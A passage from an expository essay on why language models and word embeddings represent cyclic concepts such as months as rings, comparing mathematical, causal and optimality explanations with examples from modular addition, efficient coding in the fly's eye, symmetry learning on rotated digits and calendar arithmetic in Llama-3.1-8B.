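For word embeddings, the uniqueness condition depends on a theorem that Carl Eckart and Gale Young published in 1936. Any matrix is a sum of simple components with strengths σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ σ₃ and so on, called singular values. Suppose we want to approximate the matrix with another that has at most d components, making the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. The Eckart–Young theorem states that the best choice is to keep the d strongest components and drop the rest. The remaining error is

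σ²_{d+1} + σ²_{d+2} + …

and the best approximation is unique exactly when σ_d is greater than σ_{d+1}.

For a symmetric table such as M*, the singular values are the absolute values of the eigenvalues. If each word has a single vector, the dot products can't reproduce a negative eigenvalue, so the best fit keeps the largest positive ones. In the compass example, the eigenvalues are 2.1 for the constant pattern, 0.9 for each member of the slow pair and 0.1 for the alternating pattern. In three dimensions, the best fit drops the alternating pattern, with an error of 0.01, and is unique up to rotation. In two dimensions, the best fit is not unique, because it must also drop one member of the slow pair, and dropping either gives the same error.

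Training could still fail to find the best fit. If W is the table of word vectors, gradient descent comes to rest wherever

(M* − WWᵀ)W = 0

This is true of the best fit, but also of many worse ones. For example, an embedding could keep the constant pattern, one member of the slow pair, and the alternating pattern, with an error of 0.81, and training that started exactly at this embedding would never change it.

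This stationary point is not a local minimum. If we turn the axis that holds the alternating pattern by a small angle θ towards the missing member of the slow pair, the error becomes 0.81 − 0.16 sin²θ, which is below 0.81 for any small nonzero θ. Even a tiny disturbance therefore restarts training, which can then reduce the error to 0.01. The same argument applies whenever an embedding has kept a weaker component and left out a stronger one.

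In 1989 Pierre Baldi and Kurt Hornik proved a similar result, that linear networks which compress their input have no local minima apart from the global one. For the embedding problem, Karkada and colleagues cite as a known result that gradient descent reaches the best fit with high probability.

This is why the path hardly matters. Different random starts lead to the same dot products by different routes, just as populations that start with different sex ratios all reach equality. Even a run that stops early may have found an optimum of a smaller problem. *Understanding Incremental Learning with Closed-form Solution to Gradient Flow* (2025) proves that training from small weights passes close to the best approximation with k components before it adds another component.

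Ordinary word2vec is a harder case, because it fits the dot products between the word vectors and a separate set of context vectors. Doubling every word vector along one axis and halving every context vector along it leaves these dot products unchanged. As Karkada and colleagues point out, the best fit therefore determines the word vectors only up to an arbitrary linear transformation. Such a transformation can stretch a ring into a long ellipse, so optimality doesn't explain why the months form a ring rather than an ellipse.

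The starting weights and a quantity that training conserves together explain it. In the simplest case, each axis holds one component. Let u be the total squared length of the word vectors along an axis, and v that of the context vectors. If training is gradual, u − v never changes, while uv approaches λ². Suppose λ is 0.9. If u − v starts at 0.01, u ends at 0.905 and v at 0.895, which are nearly equal. If u − v starts at 3, u ends at 3.25 and v at 0.25. In this second case, if the other member of the pair started out balanced, with u = v, the ring is an ellipse 1.9 times as long as it is wide.

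Karkada and colleagues avoid this by choosing starting weights for which the two sets match exactly. Small random starting weights make them match closely enough in practice. But then the explanation of the round shape has to include the fact that engineers set up the training with small weights. The best fit alone explains only why the months lie on an ellipse in calendar order, since stretching a ring doesn't change the order of its points.

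The case for saying that the ring exists because it is the best fit is much stronger for word embeddings than the similar case for honeycombs. Biologists have to guess what selection favoured, but engineers write down the loss and design each training step to reduce it. If they changed the loss so that a different arrangement was best, training would move towards that arrangement instead.

However, the loss that engineers wrote for word2vec differs from the one in the theorem. The best fit to M* explains the ring only because training behaves much the same under both losses, and experiments established this similarity, not a proof about optimal solutions.

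No one has proved anything like the Eckart–Young theorem for Gemma 2 2B or any other large language model. Their loss measures how well they predict the next word, and many different sets of weights could predict equally well. It is also unclear whether the ring of months helps them predict. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin warned biologists in 1979 that some traits are side effects. Their example was the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the tapering spaces between the arches under a dome. Artists decorated these spaces, but the spaces exist because resting a dome on arches creates them. The ring might also be a spandrel. Calendar arithmetic is unlikely to be the reason for it, since GPT-2 does month sums badly. The ring might help a model predict seasonal words, or it might accompany something else that does.

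### Best solutions to modular addition

There is also an optimality explanation for networks that learn modular addition. A network that already answers every sum correctly can still increase its margin, which is the smallest gap, across all sums, between the score of the right answer and the highest score of a wrong one. Simply making all the weights larger would widen this gap, so researchers compare networks whose weights have the same overall size.

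In *Feature Emergence via Margin Maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) studied networks with one layer of at least 4(p − 1) neurons that square their input. They showed that in every such network with the widest possible margin, each neuron's weights are waves of a single frequency, the phase of its output wave is the sum of the phases of its two input waves, and the network as a whole uses every frequency.

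This is an example of optima that differ but share a feature. Many networks have the widest margin, and the theorem applies equally to all of them. It could still explain why each neuron has a single frequency and why no frequency is missing, if training reaches an optimum and does so because of the margin.

The analysis by He and colleagues casts doubt on this for the missing frequencies, because each neuron settles on a frequency independently of the others. With their 512 neurons, chance was enough to cover every frequency. The theorem requires at least 88 neurons for p = 23. If 88 neurons were each assigned one of the eleven frequencies at random, a frequency would be missing in only about one run in 400. So wherever the theorem applies, chance would usually produce full coverage too. The network has the optimal structure, but apparently not because it is optimal, so explaining the structure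 by its optimality would be a mathematical version of the fallacy that Wakil and Justus describe.

The margin more plausibly explains why the waves are so clean. In He and colleagues' experiments, weight decay removed the noise, and weight decay favours networks that achieve a large margin with small weights.

Networks can also use the same circles in different ways. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, described two methods. Each places a and b on a circle at the angles wa and wb, where w is 2πk/p for some frequency k. The clock method adds the angles, as if turning a clock hand, and gives the answer c the score

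cos(w(a + b − c))

The pizza method takes the midpoint between the two points. This lies on the line through the centre at the angle w(a + b)/2, so its direction still depends on the sum. But its distance from the centre depends on how far apart a and b are, and the score becomes

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

Both are highest at the right answer. The pizza method is nearly useless when two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is close to the centre. Using several circles with different frequencies solves this problem. With p = 23, two numbers that are 11 apart have a factor of only 0.07 on the circle for frequency 1, but 0.99 on the circle for frequency 2.

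Zhong and colleagues found the clock method in small transformers with ordinary attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different parts of its input. They found the pizza method when they fixed the attention to be uniform. Both methods can answer every sum correctly, so success at the task doesn't determine which one a network uses. The explanation also has to include the network's design.

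Later work has made the distinction less sharp. If neurons square their input and their phases are evenly spread, as in the analysis by He and colleagues, the pizza's factor appears squared:

cos²(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b − c)) = ½cos(w(a + b − c)) + ¼cos(w(2a − c)) + ¼cos(w(2b − c))

The first term on the right is the clock's score. The other two are the half-sized peaks at 2a and 2b that He and colleagues reported. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argued in 2025 that transformers with uniform attention and those with ordinary attention learn the same method, with representations of the same shape. If so, these networks are a weaker example of one task having several solutions than they seemed in 2023, though the choice of frequencies is still a clear example.

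### Efficient coding in the brain

Neuroscientists explained representations by the statistics of their inputs long before anyone trained a language model. In 1961 Horace Barlow proposed that sensory neurons encode their inputs efficiently, using little of their limited capacity for signals that are rare or predictable.

Simon Laughlin tested this in 1981 on cells in the fly's eye that respond to contrast. Each cell has a limited range of responses. If noise affects all responses equally, the cell conveys the most information when it uses every part of its range equally often. Its response to a contrast s should then be proportional to the fraction of contrasts in the environment that are below s. If 60 per cent of contrasts fall within a narrow band, the cell should devote 60 per cent of its range to that band. Laughlin measured the contrasts in natural scenes, calculated the ideal curve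 and found that the cells' responses followed it closely.

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta argued in *Explanation in Computational Neuroscience* (2018) that some efficient coding explanations are non-causal. They show why a cell's response suits the statistics of its environment, and how a different environment would require a different response curve, without describing how the cell produces the response. The idea has become fairly standard in philosophy of biology. *Explanation in Biology*, a survey of the field, lists optimality and efficiency explanations among the main types of non-causal, mathematical explanation.

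The three conditions apply here too. Given Laughlin's assumptions about noise, the ideal curve is unique, and the fly's cells come close to it. The calculation leaves out evolution and the development of the eye, which determine whether the cells have this curve because it is efficient. The same question is easier to test for the ring of months, because researchers can change the text and train another network, but they can't rerun the fly's evolution.

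The predictions of efficient coding also depend heavily on how efficiency is defined. Photographs of natural scenes are roughly shift invariant, since an edge is about as likely to appear in one place as in another. Their principal components are therefore close to sines and cosines that extend across the whole image, for the same reason as the months'. Many cells in the visual cortex respond instead to a short edge at a particular place. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field obtained patterns like these from natural images by looking for a code in which only a few units are active at a time.

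Principal component analysis uses only correlations between pairs of pixels, while Olshausen and Field's method also responds to more complex regularities. The two methods also optimise different things. Either way, the symmetry of the images doesn't determine whether the code consists of waves or local edges, just as cyclic correlations didn't determine whether Prieto and colleagues' small networks formed a circle.

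## What each reading supports about new data, new models and new behaviour

An explanation of the ring of months is useful partly because it lets researchers predict things they haven't measured, such as whether another concept forms a ring or how a model will handle new inputs. The mathematical, causal and optimality readings support different predictions, and different findings would undermine each reading.

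### Other cyclic concepts

On the mathematical reading, the results for the months extend to any cyclic concept that meets the theorem's conditions. We can check those conditions without training a network, by averaging the co-occurrence of items the same distance apart, as Storan and colleagues did for the months. The fit between these averages and the individual pairs measures the symmetry, and the averages themselves give the kernel, which determines the largest wave. We need both measurements to apply the theorem to a new concept. Karkada and colleagues extend their account to colour by assuming that simple text statistics also produce the colour wheel.

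The days of the week are an obvious next case, but the difference between workdays and weekends breaks their symmetry. Shifting each day forward by one turns Friday into Saturday, and people associate the two with different activities.

To see how this would affect the ring, suppose co-occurrence halves with each day of distance, from 1 for a day with itself to 0.125 for days three apart. A fixed amount is then added to every entry within the workdays or within the weekend, and subtracted from every entry that pairs a workday with a weekend day. The table gives the angles between neighbouring days, seen from the centre of the plane of the two largest components. The second column shows how much of the variation between pairs of different days the averages account for.

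| Size of the change | Variation explained | Fri–Sat and Sun–Mon | Sat–Sun | Mon–Tue and Thu–Fri | Tue–Wed and Wed–Thu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 51° | 51° | 51° | 51° |
| 0.03 | 97% | 59° | 47° | 47° | 51° |
| 0.1 | 78% | 73° | 40° | 38° | 49° |

The weekend effect mainly strengthens one member of the slowest pair of waves, the one that peaks between Saturday and Sunday and is lowest on Wednesday. Its partner has opposite values on Saturday and Sunday, so the effect leaves it unchanged. The ring therefore stretches along the line from the weekend to Wednesday, and the gaps on either side of the weekend widen. In the last row, the widest gap is nearly twice the narrowest, although the averages still explain 78 per cent of the variation, which might suggest near symmetry.

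Gupta and colleagues measured gaps of 44 to 60 degrees, which suggests that the distortion in real models is mild. A weekend effect of 0.03 would produce a similar spread, but so would other irregularities. A weekend effect would specifically make the gaps on either side of the weekend the two widest, which the range alone can't confirm.

Plots that show the days in calendar order, such as those of Engels and colleagues, are a poor test of symmetry, because with the kernel above the days would keep that order however strong the weekend effect was. Feucht and colleagues also recovered a ring of weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B, but they trained their probe to find circles, and such a probe tends to even out any stretching.

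In the deletion experiment, the ring of months survived because many other words vary over the year. Many words also distinguish the weekend from the working week, but few seem to distinguish Tuesday from Wednesday. If few do, the causal reading also predicts that deleting the counts between days of the week should do more damage than deleting those between months, and should leave the days in two groups instead of a ring. If the ring of days survived intact, either more words track particular days than seems likely, or the explanation for the months' ring surviving is incomplete.

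On the optimality reading, we can predict the shape by working out which arrangement fits the new table best. This also works for uneven tables, including the weekday table, which the theorem doesn't strictly cover. But the prediction relies on the three conditions for optimality explanations being met. For example, it would fail if training stopped at a worse arrangement.

### Other architectures

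The proof covers only word embeddings, so its extension to large language models relies on observed agreement. Support for Karkada and colleagues' claim that the geometry is largely independent of task and architecture is therefore limited by the range of models they examined.

The evidence from Karkada and colleagues covers more tasks than architectures. Besides Gemma 2 2B, they examined EmbeddingGemma, a Google model with 308 million weights that turns a whole passage into a single vector of 768 numbers. The main components of its vectors for the 48 American states also vary slowly across the map. But both models are transformers from the same family, and GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, in which other researchers found rings, are transformers too. Karkada and colleagues also cite experiments on a different kind of data, in which Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained transformers on graphs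 and found representations that matched the leading eigenvectors of the graph's table of connections.

Prieto and colleagues trained small networks on cyclic data, and whether the networks formed a circle depended on their size and design. This is evidence against the general claim. The narrower claim that it holds for large transformers trained on ordinary text may still be true, but the similarity of those models supports it, not the theorem.

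Karkada and colleagues also report a result that their theory can't explain. When they gave Gemma 2 2B only the name of a month, "May" was out of place on the ring through all the layers. When they used the prompt "The month of the year is May", and the same wording for the other months, the distortion faded from layer to layer and the ring became more regular.

The weights and the training text were the same in both cases, so word counts can't explain the difference. Changing the prompt changed the geometry, so the prompt is one of its causes. A theory that gives each word one fixed vector can't account for this change, and Karkada and colleagues list this as a limitation.

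A defender of the theory could reply that the month "May" and the verb "may" should have separate rows in the table. Storan and colleagues got a more regular ring from their embeddings after removing most uses of the verb, so the deeper layers of Gemma end up close to what the theory predicts for the month alone. But the theory doesn't explain how the model distinguishes the two senses in a prompt. A different architecture might do this less well, or in a different layer, and its ring would then be less regular even with the same training text.

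Prompts may also supply their own statistics. Karkada and colleagues discuss an experiment by Park and colleagues in which the prompt was a random walk on a grid, and the model's representations came to reflect the grid. The theory predicts that the centre of the grid keeps its shape and the edges are distorted, which matches what Park and colleagues found. Karkada and colleagues hypothesise that the model computes co-occurrence statistics within the prompt. If they are right, the training text alone doesn't determine the geometry, and a prediction about a new model has to specify the prompt.

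If the dot products between a new model's representations of the months depend only on how far apart the months are, it follows mathematically that the components must be waves, whatever the architecture. But researchers can check this condition only by measuring the representations whose shape they wanted to predict.

The causal reading supports a prediction about an unmeasured model if its training resembles that of the models already studied. A model trained on similar text from small starting weights probably has the ring. The prediction is less certain for a model with large starting weights, because Saxe and colleagues found that large starting weights made internal similarities differ between networks trained on the same data. The optimality reading supports less here, because nobody has shown that every good solution for a language model's loss contains a ring.

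### Inputs that the model hasn't seen

The ring describes how a model represents months that it has read about many times. It does not by itself show that the model has learned the symmetry, so that what it learns about one item will carry over to the others. Perin and Deny (2024; final version in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, 2025) tested an inference of this kind with images in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*. They compare the problem to that of a child who sees toys from every side but heavy furniture from only a few.

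One experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and rotated each image in equal steps through a full turn. The networks were trained on all these images except the upright ones of a single digit, such as 5. A network that had learned that rotation doesn't change a digit should recognise an upright 5.

They trained three common networks: a multilayer perceptron, in which every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next; a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the image; and a vision transformer. They repeated the experiment with each of the ten digits as the incomplete one. With eight angles, the networks did almost as well on ordinary test images as on the training images, but considerably worse on the missing upright ones. Training for more than a thousand passes through the data didn't help. Accuracy improved gradually as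 the number of angles increased, and with enough angles the networks succeeded.

To explain this, Perin and Deny used the fact that an infinitely wide network behaves like kernel regression, a simpler method that predicts a new input's label from the training labels, using a measure of how similar each pair of inputs is. The network's architecture determines this measure, which is called the neural kernel and is unrelated to the co-occurrence kernel of the months.

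Take one image from each of two classes, with N rotated copies of each. Label the first class +1 and the second −1, and arrange the 2N copies in a cycle so that the classes alternate. If the similarity of two copies depends only on their distance in this cycle, the table of similarities K is circulant and has waves as its eigenvectors, just like the months' table. Perin and Deny proved that if one copy is missing from the training data, the error of the prediction for it is

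ε = (1/λ_N) / ⟨1/λ⟩

where λ_N is the eigenvalue of the fastest wave and ⟨1/λ⟩ is the average of 1/λ over all the waves.

The formula follows from a standard result about leaving out one point. If y is the list of labels, the error at point i is the ith entry of K⁻¹y divided by the ith diagonal entry of K⁻¹. The labels alternate between +1 and −1, so they are the fastest wave, and multiplying them by K⁻¹ divides them by λ_N. In a circulant table, every diagonal entry of K⁻¹ equals ⟨1/λ⟩. Dividing the entries of K⁻¹y by this value gives the formula. The prediction is 1 − ε times the correct label, so it has the right sign only if ε is below 1.

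The compass points show what the formula implies. Label north and south +1, label east and west −1, leave out north, and treat the three earlier kernels as measures of similarity:

| C(0), C(1), C(2) | Shape | Error ε | Prediction for north (correct: +1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.5, 0.1 | a ring in compass order | 3.15 | −2.15 |
| 1, 0.1, 0.7 | two clusters of opposites | 0.34 | +0.66 |
| 1, 0.2, 0.2 | a regular tetrahedron | 1.14 | −0.14 |

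All three tables are perfectly symmetric, but only the second gives the right answer. The table that produces the clearest ring does worst. Its slow waves are strong because neighbours are similar, but in this task neighbours have opposite labels. A ring can therefore make generalisation harder on some tasks.

Perin and Deny identify two changes that reduce the error. Moving the two classes further apart increases λ_N, which shrinks the numerator. Adding more angles gives more waves tiny eigenvalues, which increases the denominator. Both changes make the missing image easier to classify by its nearest neighbours, which doesn't require the network to detect the symmetry. When the copies are far apart, classifying by neighbours can give the wrong answer. For instance, an upside-down 4 may look more like a 6 than like an upright 4.

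Real digits don't alternate evenly around a cycle, so Perin and Deny averaged the similarity table to make it circulant. They acknowledge that they had no justification for this in advance. For pairs of digits, the formula still tracked the exact error of infinitely wide perceptrons and roughly matched the error of ordinary trained ones. With all ten digits and 13 images of each, it reproduced the gradual rise in accuracy, though only qualitatively.

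A network can generalise perfectly if its design includes the symmetry. Some convolutional networks average each filter's responses over the whole image before the final layer, so moving the image doesn't change the output. All the shifted copies of an image are then equally similar, some eigenvalues are zero and the error falls to zero. These networks recognised digits at missing positions, while convolutional networks that ended in a fully connected layer did not generalise well in the same test. The formula fits the averaging networks less well for rotations, which neither design includes. Their errors were remarkably small but not zero, and Perin and Deny suspect that these networks use local details that rotated copies share.

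The theory applies when training hardly changes the network's measure of similarity, which is a serious limitation because networks that form rings do so by learning new representations. Perin and Deny found similar behaviour in ordinary trained networks, but they don't rule out success with other starting weights, larger datasets or deeper networks. They note that methods that show a network pairs of transformed images do better, and can partly extend rotations to new classes of object. None of their experiments involved language.

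Perin and Deny's result doesn't conflict with Curie's principle, which applies to the data a network trains on. They mention proofs that when the training data contain every transformation, the average over many networks respects the symmetry, as we would expect from the principle. If the upright 5s are missing, the training data are no longer symmetric. Rotating a digit still doesn't change which digit it is, but the network learns only from the images.

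The calendar is similar. December is to January as March is to April, but text doesn't contain equally many examples of every calculation with months. Feucht and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B which month comes up to twelve months after a given month, and it answered 82 per cent of the questions correctly. Most of the errors were on questions that cross the end of the year, such as two months after December. The starting month affects the model's accuracy, so its behaviour doesn't have the symmetry of the calendar, even though its representations of the months form a ring.

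### From a circle to an algorithm

Llama-3.1-8B represents the months in a ring, but it does calendar sums by ordinary addition rather than by rotating around that ring. Feucht and colleagues showed this with a series of interventions.

They first located the calculation by searching for a small set of directions in the representation where copying values from one prompt to another would predictably change the answer. For instance, copying the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer to December. At the last position in the prompt, this worked more than 95 per cent of the time just before a group of neurons in layer 18. Just after those neurons, copying the starting month succeeded about 80 percentage points less often, but copying the answer worked. The results were similar for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums, which suggested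 that the model uses the same neurons for all of them.

The ring's location showed that the guess was wrong. Feucht and colleagues found the ring throughout the layers at the position of the month's name. At the last position, where the model combines the two inputs, they couldn't reliably find a ring until layers 22 to 25.

Copying values from calendar questions into ordinary sums gave more direct evidence. If the model calculated by moving around a ring of twelve, it couldn't distinguish a total of 3 from a total of 15, because both are March. But when Feucht and colleagues copied values from month questions with these totals into a sum, the model gave different numbers. It gave the expected total in over 60 per cent of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high, and never answered with a month. When they instead copied values from "6+8=" into a month question, the model answered February.

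The model does use circles for the addition, but their periods are 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. On the circle with period 10, numbers with the same last digit, such as 4, 14 and 24, are at the same point. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) had already reported a separate circular representation for each digit in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) had proposed that language models arrange numbers on a helix and add them by the clock method.

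Feucht and colleagues trained probes to find these circles in ordinary sums, then used the same probes to change the totals in calendar questions. The answers changed to match, although the researchers had to set the values to ten times their usual size. They also identified 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of the group in layer 18, that do most of the adding. Switching these off cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 per cent, while switching off all the others in the group cut it only to 86 per cent.

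Karkada and colleagues correctly cite this work as evidence that models use wave-like structure for addition, but the ring of months is not the structure the models add with. We therefore can't infer from the shape of a representation at one position how the model uses it at another.

The theorem about waves supports no conclusion about the algorithm, since it concerns only the positions of the months. The optimality reading might lead us to expect the ring method, because a calculation with period 12 would avoid converting the total to a month. This conversion is a weak point, since the model had often calculated the right total for questions it got wrong, such as twenty months after October. The right total appeared in 63 per cent of the tests. Reusing one mechanism for many tasks may be optimal for the training text as a whole, but this defence of the optimality reading redefines the problem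 after seeing the solution, and the same approach could have defended the ring method just as easily.

Only interventions revealed the algorithm, and these support conclusions about the one model and the addition questions that Feucht and colleagues tested. They didn't test questions such as which month is four months before July, or work out how the model converts 14 to February. Llama might use the ring for one of these, and another model might use it for addition.

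### The inferences compared

| Inference to | Mathematical reading | Causal reading | Optimality reading | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another cyclic concept | A ring in the best fit, if the measured table is close to shift invariant and the slowest wave is the largest | A ring, if the words around the concept vary over the cycle as seasonal words do | The best-fitting shape, even for an uneven table | An asymmetry such as the weekend effect, or a kernel that favours a faster wave |
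| Another architecture | A ring, if training fits the dot products to the table | A probable ring, if the text, training and starting weights are similar | A ring, if every good solution for the model's loss contains one | A model without a ring despite similar text and training |
| Unseen inputs | Correct behaviour, if the design includes the symmetry | Correct behaviour, if tests on withheld inputs of the same kind succeed | Good performance on the training data, with no guarantee beyond them | Failure on a withheld case, as with the upright digits |
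| The algorithm | No conclusion | The steps that interventions confirm, for the model and tasks tested | A hypothesis to test | Interventions that reveal a different calculation, as in Llama-3.1-8B |
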